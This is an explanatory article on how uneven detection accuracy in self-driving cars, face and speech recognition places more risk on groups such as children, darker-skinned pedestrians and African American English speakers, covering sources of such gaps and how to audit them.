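# How uneven AI capability distributes harm between groups without an explicit choice

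## How a system can put one group at more risk without a rule that says so

Implicit harm allocation occurs when a system harms some groups more than others because it works less well for them, rather than because of a rule about whom to favour. It can arise wherever software has to find, recognise or understand people before it can treat them safely. Examples include pedestrian detection in cars, face recognition, speech recognition, medical devices and language models.

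Suppose a self-driving car's software contains no instruction about whom to spare in a crash. The code that steers and brakes is meant to slow or stop the car for any person ahead, regardless of age. The car finds people using a detector, a model that marks where people or objects are in an image and gives each mark a confidence score between 0 and 1. If this detector misses children more often than adults, the car is more likely to brake late or not at all when a child steps out than when an adult does, on the same street and at the same speed, even though no rule in the software calls for that difference.

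The difference becomes a risk when the score determines whether the car brakes. A car cannot stop for every faint mark in an image, so its engineers set a decision threshold, the confidence score above which the system acts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The car brakes for an adult in plain view, who scores 0.9, but not for a shadow, which scores 0.2. It also doesn't brake for a child beside a parked van, who scores 0.4. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, people who tend to get lower scores are at more risk.

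Engineers count two kinds of resulting mistakes. A miss, or false negative, is a person the system fails to detect, and the miss rate is the share of people present whom it misses. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where there is no one. False alarms are dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can be hit from behind. Suppose 100 adults and 100 children cross in front of a test car, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses 10 adults and 20 children, giving miss rates of 10% and 20%. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.3, the detector misses 6 adults and 12 children, but the car brakes for shadows more often. The detector now misses fewer people in both groups, but it still misses children twice as often as adults.

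A capability gap is a difference in how well one system performs for two groups of people. Testers look for one with a detection-disparity audit, which compares the system's error rates between groups under stated conditions. Those conditions can strongly affect the result. For example, if the children in the test images stand farther from the camera than the adults, the comparison reflects the effect of distance as well as age.

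### When a machine knows who is there and chooses

Much of the public debate about self-driving cars and harm began with a different scenario, drawn from philosophy, in which the machine can see everyone in danger and chooses a victim. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a runaway tram whose driver can do nothing except choose between two narrow tracks. The first has five workmen on it and the second has a single workman, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people accept the driver steering towards one man and are appalled by the judge executing an innocent one. Philosophers have since devised many variants, and the problem of explaining why such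 similar cases draw opposite verdicts became known as the trolley problem.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) adapted the tram dilemma to self-driving cars. Visitors to its website saw a car in an unavoidable accident and chose which of two outcomes they preferred. In one scenario, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

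Across all the other factors, the probability that respondents spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones. They most often spared a baby, a little girl, a little boy and a pregnant woman. The figure does not measure world opinion, because respondents were self-selected visitors to the site and the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the original purpose of the exercise as purely descriptive. It also discusses a proposal to automate such decisions by aggregating people's answers to the survey. Researchers now put the same nine comparisons to language models, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

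A car that followed the survey would allocate harm by an explicit rule, identifying the people in its path and steering according to a ranking. Lawmakers can see such a rule and forbid it. The ethical rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017 would prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, as Awad and colleagues noted. German law now bars automated vehicles from prioritizing one human life over another based on personal characteristics, according to the law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, though it does not expressly forbid considering the number of lives at stake.

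The car with the uneven detector puts the people whom respondents most wanted to spare at greater risk. A ban on ranking people by age would not change this, because the car has no such ranking. An inspector who read its crash-avoidance code line by line would find that it treats everyone equally.

### How ordinary driving distributes risk

A machine can divide danger between people without facing a dilemma. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, noted that at 100 kilometres an hour a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry about eight, and that nobody can predict with certainty what other road users will do in that time. Some risk is therefore always present, and the vehicle, or its programmer in advance, has to decide how much to accept and who bears it. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room moves some risk from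 one person to another. Goodall argued that this is an ethical decision, though most drivers would not describe it as one.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argued that automated vehicles distribute risks between road users in regular traffic, "either explicitly or implicitly". They note that ethicists who write about unavoidable crashes treat the collision as certain and discuss only how bad it would be, while engineers try to make collisions less probable and leave aside who would suffer in them. But any manoeuvre changes both the probability and the severity of a collision for several people at once. A car travelling between a lorry and a bicycle has to take some position between them, which a rule to brake does not specify, and moving away from one brings it closer to the other.

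Some manufacturers have openly considered how their cars distribute risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in the published version of the same paper, cited patents in which Google and later Waymo described weighing the probability of a bad event against its severity. They also cited a Google patent for moving a car sideways within its lane, away from a large vehicle and closer to a small one. Other manufacturers may settle on a distribution of risk "either consciously or unconsciously" just by telling the car to keep to the middle of its lane.

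Krügel and Uhl tested whether the public would choose the middle by showing 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and letting them slide it left or right. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position made a collision least likely. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and towards the one with fewer, even though this raised the total chance of a crash. They did much the same when asked to imagine themselves inside the car. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up correctly named the middle as the position with the lowest chance of a collision. Minimising collisions is therefore only one of several ways to distribute risk, and these participants on average preferred another.

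That experiment, however, was a survey about where a car should drive once it has detected everyone around it, so extending it to detection errors is an inference, though a short one. Goodall listed perceptual errors among the causes of collisions, along with hardware failures, software bugs and errors of reasoning. Roff (2018) supplied the mechanism in *The folly of trolleys*. Roff expected self-driving cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting when sensors reveal only part of the situation. The car cannot determine the true state of the street with certainty, so it uses a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and a policy π, which assigns an action to each belief.

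The car in the opening example has a single policy π for everyone, and the inequality comes from its belief *b*. When an adult stands beside the van, the belief that a person is ahead is strong enough for π to return "brake". When a child stands in the same spot, the belief is weaker, so π returns "carry on". The same reasoning applies beyond this particular model to any car that acts on an uncertain estimate, if the estimate is worse for some people than for others.

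### Why everyday situations matter more than dilemmas

Trolley cases are still useful. Philosophers can compare two similar cases to work out which differences matter morally, psychologists can vary one feature at a time and collect judgments, and teachers find that the cases start arguments in class. They also revealed a practical problem for anyone who wants safer cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, but would themselves rather ride in a car that protects its passengers at all costs.

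The trolley case is a poor model of how cars harm people. It describes an unavoidable collision in which the car can still choose whom to hit, and those conditions rarely occur together. A car whose systems have failed cannot steer towards a chosen victim, while one with enough time and control to choose can often stop. At low speed the car may have time to choose between a pedestrian and a wall, but the pedestrian might die where the passenger would only be hurt, so the choice is no longer between one life and another. Rarity alone doesn't make the problem irrelevant, because rare events do happen over enough kilometres and the car will respond to them in some way. The more serious problem is that in the trolley case someone states a principle and a programmer installs it. A neural network detector learns from examples instead, so if it fails to detect a child, nobody can trace the failure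 to a particular line of code.

Cars often pass pedestrian crossings where a van blocks the view. A human driver slows down by feel, and one driver's habits make little difference to the total number of injuries. The developer of an automated vehicle has to specify how unsure the system must be before the car slows down, and by how much. Those figures apply to every car of that model at every crossing, and so does any weakness in the detector, because each car carries a copy. A difference in risk that no single driver would notice can therefore add up to injuries across a fleet. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that automated vehicles already operate in some US cities.

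The European Commission's expert report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) also treats the dilemma as a "limit case" and gives priority to the broader question of how the crashes that remain will be distributed among categories of road user. It proposes that developers might calibrate cars to reduce strong disparities in harm relative to time spent on the road, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or leaving more room for young children, whose movements are harder to predict. The proposal is conditional on the car being able to detect these road users accurately and reliably. An explicit rule to slow down near children protects only the children the car detects, so if it detects some groups less reliably than others, the rule may leave part of the inequality in place.

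### Whether an unchosen gap is only an error

A critic might accept all this about lane position and still object to calling a detector's mistakes an "allocation". An engineer who moves the car half a metre away from a cyclist and towards a van is making a tradeoff, giving up one thing to get another. But when a detector fails to find a child, no adult is safer as a result. On this view, a capability gap is a defect that the developer should repair, like a weak brake hose, and describing it as distributing harm wrongly implies that someone made a decision.

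The critic is right that some gaps may close without making anyone worse off, and then there is no tradeoff to argue about. But implicit harm allocation, as defined here, requires only that harm fall more heavily on one group because the system works less well for that group. It can happen without a tradeoff or a decision. A weak brake hose endangers whoever is in front of the car, whereas the detector's fault puts people of some ages at more risk than others, whether the developer planned the gap, tolerated it or didn't know about it.

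Error rates cannot show which of these is true. That requires other evidence, such as what the developer found in testing before release, which alternatives it rejected, and why it set the threshold where it did. Roff similarly argued that it is absurd to hold a car to a moral duty not to kill, but quite reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

Intent matters morally, but its absence does not settle whether a developer is to blame. Foot distinguished what people aim at, as an end or a means, from what they merely foresee, but warned against making too much of the difference. In her example, merchants sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous. The deaths were not part of their plan, but Foot held that morality and law would count them as murderers anyway. A developer that measures a gap, understands the danger and releases the car unchanged at least foresees the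 harm, although its reasons may be far better than the merchants' were. A developer that never compared the groups foresees no particular harm, so any charge against it would be that it should have compared them.

An audit can show that a system's error rates differ between groups under test conditions, but it does not by itself show why they differ or who knew about the difference. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a US court considers whether a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended that result.

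## Where capability gaps come from, and the choices behind them

A capability gap can arise at any stage of building a system, and more than one stage can contribute to the same gap. For a self-driving car, these stages range from choosing a camera to choosing the streets where the car will drive. The people who decide at each stage may consider only price, speed or average accuracy, and may never compare how well the system works for different groups.

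### What the sensor picks up

A detector can use only what its sensors record, and later processing cannot restore detail that the camera never captured. In a camera image, a short or distant person covers few pixels, and a person in the dark barely stands out from the background. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019), a review of research on automated vehicles, notes that data from on-board sensors directly affect the car's later actions, including route planning and obstacle avoidance.

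*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined skin tone and light separately, using photographs annotated for both and artificially darkened pictures. The detector performed worse in darker images for people of every skin tone. Even in good light, it found lighter-skinned people more often and with more confidence, so poor light cannot fully explain that difference. The finding about skin tone is less certain, because the collection had relatively few pictures of people with darker skin, and the scores varied more when the researchers compared samples of equal size.

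Automated vehicles can combine cameras with radar, ultrasonic detectors and lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses and so does not need daylight. A developer who leaves out lidar to save money may accept weaker detection at night, and the added risk falls on people who walk at night.

### Who is in the training data

Developers train a detector on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Few of those pedestrians are children, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) suggests two reasons. Children under 15 made up 18% of the population in 2018 in France, home of the institute behind one widely used dataset, and they are often in school during working hours. A team that films streets on weekday mornings will therefore record few children without deciding to leave them out. Weather and light can be skewed in the same way. In *Data Annotation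 Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), practitioners reported that daylight and clear skies dominate driving datasets.

Filtering can further shrink a group's share of the training data. African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open text collections for training language models, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English, according to figures that Mojarad and Tang (2026) cite in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*.

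Experiments support scarce training data as a cause, but only for some groups. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, trained several versions of a face detector, each without one ethnic group but with the same number of training images. They tested every version on the same images, matched for difficulty across groups. With no Black faces in training, the detector found 83.5% of Black faces, compared with 85.7% when the researchers left out Asian faces and 86.5% when they left out Indian faces. The standard deviation of the groups' detection rates rose from 0.024 to 0.033. But leaving out Asian faces did not make Asian faces harder to find. Even when training included every group, the detector found Black faces least often, and it found White faces, by far the most numerous in the dataset, slightly less often than Asian and Indian ones. One annotator judged everyone's ethnicity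 by appearance, so the group labels may contain errors.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied the mix more finely. They further trained partly trained models on 11 versions of a dataset, all the same size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that read chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this further training included any. A model that classified skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training included none from there. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether more examples would help the group.

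Alloula and colleagues' explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it turns each image or text. If the representations of two groups overlap, most of what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if they are far apart, the model needs examples of both. The researchers proved a limited version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, and found a matching correlation in their experiments. They studied classifiers, not pedestrian detectors, so a developer would have to repeat the test on a detector before concluding whether more pictures of children would help.

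With a fixed budget, each extra image of one group replaces an image of another. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore treats dataset design as part of the learning procedure. Equal numbers of images don't guarantee equal performance, because some examples are harder to learn from than others. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) points out that this difference can persist even in perfectly balanced data.

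### How people label the data

If nobody has labeled a person in a training image, the detector may learn nothing from that person, or learn the wrong thing. Training normally treats every unlabeled part of an image as background, so a detector that finds an unlabeled pedestrian is penalized for a false alarm.

Such omissions are common. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of street images, were missing or inaccurate. The corrected labels included many additional pedestrians who appear small in the images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled objects of all kinds in four datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 5.1% in Cityscapes,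 another set of street images. The KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' carelessness, because it includes regions they had deliberately marked to be ignored.

Size accounts for much of the rest. The missing labels in KITTI amounted to 57.4% of the number of original labels when every object was counted, but 2.4% when the count included only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence. Neither count compared adults with children, but if annotators overlook small figures more often, they probably overlook children more often too. The same omissions can hide the problem in testing, because a detector isn't penalised for missing a child nobody labelled.

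Some labelling decisions are deliberate. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) found in *Ambiguous Annotations* that removing highly ambiguous figures from a pedestrian detector's training data improved its average score and saved time and money. They warned that a developer has to understand the dataset first, or the remaining images may no longer represent the people on the street. In speech recognition, transcribers decide whether to write down exactly what a speaker said. A transcriber who hears "She happy", a regular construction in African American English, can keep it or insert "is". Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) compared four human and two machine transcripts of the same ten hours of speech in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*. They concluded that a speech recogniser's output depends on such decisions by the people who transcribed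 its training data.

### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts a model to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss is normally an average over all the training examples, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data:

average loss = (share of adults × loss for adults) + (share of children × loss for children)

Suppose 97% of the people in the images are adults and 3% are children, and the detector misses 5% of the adults and 26% of the children. Real training uses a smoother measure of error, but if the loss were the miss rate, the average would be 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 26% = 5.63%. Halving the child miss rate to 13% would lower the average by 0.39 percentage points. Cutting the adult miss rate from 5% to 4.6% would lower it by about the same amount. If the improvement for adults is easier to achieve, training will tend to produce it first, and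 a model with limited capacity may never achieve the improvement for children.

An engineer who wants as few missed people as possible could defend this weighting. Either change would spare about 390 of every 100,000 people from being missed, so the engineer has no reason to prefer one to the other. But this defence assumes that the images contain children in the same proportion as the streets do. It also doesn't account for each child being about five times as likely to be missed as each adult. If the two groups counted equally, halving the child miss rate would lower the average miss rate by 6.5 points, while the adult improvement would lower it by only 0.2. Whichever weights the developer uses, they determine how much one group's errors count relative to another's.

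Speech recognisers can become more accurate on average without narrowing the gap between groups. Mojarad and Tang tested them on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and measured how many errors were associated with particular features of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "She happy". Larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall, but the errors associated with these features did not consistently decrease.

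### Compression to fit small hardware

A model that runs well in a data centre may be too large or slow for a phone or a car. Developers shrink it by removing some of its connections or layers (pruning), storing its numbers less precisely (quantization), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). They then usually check that average accuracy has held up.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, showed that a speech recogniser can improve on average while getting worse for one group. They removed the top two of 32 layers from the part that processes sound, and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. The overall word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, fell from 21.6% to 21.1%. For Black speakers it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, the only significant increase for any ethnic group. A developer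 comparing only the averages would have chosen the smaller model without using any information about ethnicity.

When the researchers removed eight layers, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. But Black speakers' error rate was about twice that of Asian speakers both before and after, so both groups' error rates rose by roughly the same proportion. Gaps between accents in a second collection of recordings did not clearly widen.

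The method of compression also affects the gaps between groups. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) set half the weights in a large version of the speech recogniser Whisper to zero. The word error rate rose by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers, more than doubling the gap between them. Distillation narrowed gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons. Two ways of storing numbers in four bits harmed different groups. With one of them, the smallest Whisper model produced runaway or endlessly repeating transcripts for 30.3% of recordings by speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, up from 4.55%. This comparison rests on only 66 recordings.

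Results for other kinds of model are mixed too. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compared 11 methods on language models and found that moderate compression preserved knowledge of famous and obscure subjects at similar rates. More aggressive compression affected retention unevenly, but the models did not simply lose knowledge of obscure subjects. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes compression that reduces bias, but also reports that pruning more than half of a spoken-keyword recognition model can sharply widen the gap between women and men. None of these experiments involved pedestrian detectors, but they give an auditor reason to test the version that will run in the car, because results for the full-sized model may not apply to it.

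### What a decision threshold implies about costs

Once the model is finished, someone has to set its decision threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is ahead. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm, such as the risk of a rear-end collision, and c_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, since it is a mistake only when nobody is there. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Braking is at least as good when

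(1 − p) × c_FA ≤ p × c_miss

which rearranges to a rule: act if the probability of a person is at least c_FA/(c_FA + c_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The car brakes fully for the child beside the parked van, who scored 0.4, only at the lower threshold, where it also brakes fully for the shadow that scored 0.2. The rule also works in reverse. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.75 is acting as if a false alarm were three times as bad as missing a person. Both uses of the rule require that the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 40% of the marks scored 0.4 really are people. Developers have to check this, because a detector's confidence scores do not automatically behave that way.

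Many systems have no deliberately chosen threshold. They pick the most probable of several classes, such as road, building and person. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that this default is itself a rule about costs, and that "choices about these numbers have already been made". If every confusion between two classes has the same cost λ, the expected cost of choosing class k is λ × (1 − the probability of k), which is lowest for the most probable class. Picking the most probable class therefore gives the same decisions as a rule that counts mistaking a pedestrian for road as no worse than mistaking road for a pedestrian.

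Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, illustrated the alternative with an object that has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as falsely detecting one, choosing "street" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and choosing "dog" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The system should therefore choose "dog", although "street" is more probable. The threshold formula gives the same result, since 0.4 is above 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33.

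The effect on a real network's output is large. In the 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues applied three sets of costs to the output of the same trained network, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. With the default costs, the network correctly labelled 94.98% of the pixels that belonged to people on the road ahead. "Altruistic" costs, which put people outside the car first, raised this to 99.81%, but more than half of the pixels then labelled "person" were something else. "Egoistic" costs, which put the passenger first, lowered the share to 70.07%. The researchers invented the costs as extreme cases, and missing some pixels doesn't necessarily mean missing a pedestrian. With the default costs, the network mostly overlooked small parts of partly hidden people.

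An engineer can use a default without holding the view it implies, but the car brakes or fails to brake in the same way whatever the engineer believes. A stronger objection is that the class label need not decide anything, because the software that plans the car's movements could use the full probabilities and slow down for a 20% chance of a person. But that software would still need a rule for when to slow down, and the rule would then contain the valuation.

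A threshold chosen for these reasons, without regard to groups of people, can still change the size of the gap between them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured miss rates at four thresholds for 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the detector ALFNet's overall miss rate from 7% to 61%. For another detector, Cascade R-CNN, the overall rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%, but the gap in miss rates between pedestrians whose right knee was hidden and those whose knee was visible grew from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points.

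### Where the system is used

A detector with the same error rates can do more harm in a different place. With the miss rates in the example above, it overlooks 5.63% of people where 3% are children, and 15.5% outside a school where half are children.

Error rates can also change with the setting, for example if a company uses a detector trained mainly on sunny streets for a night service. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding which subgroup loses accuracy after such a change. It separates two reasons for the loss. The inputs may have changed, for instance because more people wear dark coats, or the same input may now call for a different answer. The company chooses the streets and hours of operation, and can change them after seeing the results.

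### Whether physical difficulty is anyone's choice

A developer might attribute much of this to physical conditions the company didn't create, such as children's size and darkness at night, and would be partly right. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ, so unequal error rates don't prove that anyone built the model badly. One such difference may be the smaller size of children's bounding boxes in images, which *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) mentions when discussing children's higher miss rates.

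But "best possible" means best with the measurements available, and the developer chose how to take them. The danger also depends on how fast the car drives. Suppose a person's height in the image, in pixels, is 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance, and the detector becomes reliable at 50 pixels. It then reliably detects a 1.75-metre adult from 35 metres away, but a 1.1-metre child only from 22 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour, so it can stop for the adult but not for the child. From 50 kilometres an hour it needs about 21 metres and can stop for both.

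The child is equally hard to see in both cases, and the choice of speed determines whether this leads to a collision. A higher-resolution camera would extend both detection distances, and a route away from schools would put fewer children at risk. Each of these measures would cost money, lengthen journeys or reduce service to people who live near the school, and a company may have good reasons to reject one. It would then be choosing to accept a risk to children in order to avoid those drawbacks.

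### How an auditor tells the causes apart

The basic method is to change one stage while keeping the others fixed, then see whether the gap changes.

| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Record the same scenes with a better camera or an additional sensor |
| Training data | Retrain with different group shares and the same total number of images |
| Labels | Relabel a sample and compare how many people in each group had no label |
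| Objective | Retrain with more weight on one group's errors |
| Compression | Run the full and compressed models on the same images |
| Threshold | Recalculate each group's miss rate at several thresholds |
| Place of use | Compare group shares and error rates at the test sites and in service |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to decide which of these tests to try first. They split the difference between two groups' error rates into differences in noise, variance and bias. Noise is the error that even the best model would make with the available measurements. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample rather than another. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that remains because the chosen type of model cannot fit the group's data well. More examples can reduce variance. A gap due to noise requires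 new measurements, such as from another sensor, and a gap due to bias requires a different model.

To estimate how much more data would help, the auditor trains the model on larger and larger samples and plots each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that these curves roughly follow αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the level at which it flattens out. If the miss rate for children falls from 34% to 29% and then 26% as the number of images of children doubles twice, more images should help. If it had stayed at 26% throughout, the auditor would look at the sensor or the type of model instead. Comparing two models on the same measurements helps to tell these two causes apart, because the noise is the same for both models. It is hard to estimate δ from samples of realistic size, and Chen and colleagues tested their method on predictions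 of income, hospital deaths and book ratings, not on images.

*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes a system that detects voice disorders but performed poorly for some age and sex groups. The researchers suspected that the cause was the uneven numbers of healthy and ill speakers in each group, so they retrained the system on batches with equal numbers. Performance did not significantly improve, and they concluded that the imbalance was not a significant cause. However, their test could not rule out a shortage of different voices as a cause, because drawing equal batches from the same recordings adds no new speakers.

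An auditor who cannot retrain the model can still check whether a gap between groups remains after accounting for other factors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests using only pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall, to check whether differences in size explained the gaps between postures. Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for background noise in recordings and found that the differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting they checked. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting the test data so that a factor such as distance has the same distribution in both groups. They caution that this can mislead if the test data are unrepresentative, unless the auditor knows how the data were selected.

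If the gap in miss rates between adults and children disappears when an auditor compares figures of equal height in pixels, children's smaller size in the image is a likely cause. But children on the street are still shorter than adults, and the car still misses more of them. The audit therefore needs the overall miss rates to show who is at risk, and the rates matched by height to help explain why.

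## How to plan and calculate a detection-disparity audit

An auditor starts by identifying a harm, because the harm determines which error to count. A car may hit a pedestrian because its detection system missed them, or be hit from behind because a false alarm made it brake. When police use face recognition to look for a suspect, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so an audit that counted only misses would overlook that harm.

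One missed detection rarely causes a collision. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* notes that a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many images as the car approaches, which gives the detector several chances to detect them. Misses become dangerous if they continue until the car can no longer stop in time. The car in the previous section needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, so the distances just beyond that matter most. Suppose an auditor collects daytime street images that show 2,000 adults and 200 children between 22 and 30 metres from the camera. The detector misses 100 of the adults and 30 of the children.

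### Which groups to compare

Discrimination laws list traits such as age, sex, race and disability. A detector responds to shapes and contrasts, so it may work badly for groups those laws don't list. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared pedestrians by whether their legs were together, whether an elbow was bent and which way they faced. The image dataset already recorded which way each person faced, and software derived the leg and elbow labels from the marked positions of people's joints. The software counted a knee as bent if it was more than 12 degrees from straight, but it could miss joints that bent towards or away from the camera. People side-on to the car are worth measuring separately because they are often crossing the road.

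An auditor can also group people by clothing. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, an American crash-test institute, describes tests with four outfits, including one with reflective strips in a pattern like the one road workers wear.

The results of an audit covering mobility aids depend heavily on how the auditor groups them. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025), a survey about pavements, had separate groups for people with canes, walkers, mobility scooters, manual wheelchairs and motorised wheelchairs, and let respondents name other aids. It had no main group for white canes, because respondents had to judge photographs by eye. A pedestrian audit has a strong reason to include white-cane users, since a blind person cannot see that a car is failing to slow down. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*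 (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that wheelchairs also differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, while existing image collections record only that a wheelchair is present.

Each extra group also raises the chance of a false finding. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real gap exists and tests each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one gap looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The auditor should therefore name the main comparisons before seeing any results and treat the others as leads to check on new images.

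### Labelling people in images

Street images do not record the ages or ethnic origins of the people in them, so annotators label what they perceive. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* defined a child as a person before puberty, but an annotator can judge only roughly from a photograph whether someone meets that definition.

Researchers commonly label skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types describe how readily skin burns in the sun, or the newer ten-shade Monk scale. Moussi and colleagues chose perceived ethnicity instead. They found that the same man's skin could look lighter or darker depending on the lighting, and noted that European Union law refers to racial or ethnic origin. Skin tone is the better label if the auditor suspects that the detector struggles with low contrast between skin and background, but ethnicity may be more useful in a legal complaint.

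Skin tone is hard to label in small figures. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) began with a random sample of all the pedestrians in a large driving dataset, and found that even a single annotator labelled the same figure differently on different occasions. They then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. For most of these, three online workers each chose between lighter skin, darker skin, "cannot tell" and "not a person", and a label was accepted if two of the three agreed. The "cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the results. But the figures nobody can label are mostly small, poorly lit or partly hidden, and a detector is more likely to miss those too, so an audit of labelled people tends to describe the easier cases.

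In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, two annotators worked independently and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of people on whom the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on whom they would be expected to agree if each assigned the same number of each label at random. Suppose two annotators label the 2,200 people in the example. Both label 180 of them as children and 1,980 as adults. They disagree about the other 40, and each labels 20 of those 40 as children. They therefore agree on 98.2% of people. Each labeled 200 people as children and 2,000 as adults, so chance would produce agreement on (200/2,200)² + (2,000/2,200)², or 83.5%. Kappa is (0.982 − 0.835)/(1 − 0.835), or about 0.89. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.81 is "almost perfect",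 and the age labels in *Bias Behind the Wheel* scored between 0.83 and 0.93.

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. If 20 of the 200 people labeled as children are really short adults, and the detector misses them at the adult rate of 5%, then one of the 30 misses is an adult. The true miss rate for children is 29/180, or 16.1%, rather than 30/200, or 15%. Random mistakes like these make the gap look smaller than it is. If annotators tend to label any tiny figure a child, their mistakes can make the gap look larger, because the detector misses tiny figures more often whatever their age.

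### Photographs, simulation, track tests and operating records

An auditor can run thousands of photographs of real people on real streets through a detector in an afternoon, but it is hard to find enough people from small groups. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate skin tones in widely used collections of face images. None of the collections, including those researchers had built for fairness tests, had a substantial share of people in the five darkest shades on the Monk scale.

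Auditors can stage scenes that existing datasets lack, but staging loses some realism. The main driving datasets do not distinguish people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes from other pedestrians, so Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed more than 28,000 images of them. However, graduate students played the mobility-aid users, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, in one car park on one day. The camera was also on a pole four metres high, so the images show them from a different angle than a car's camera would.

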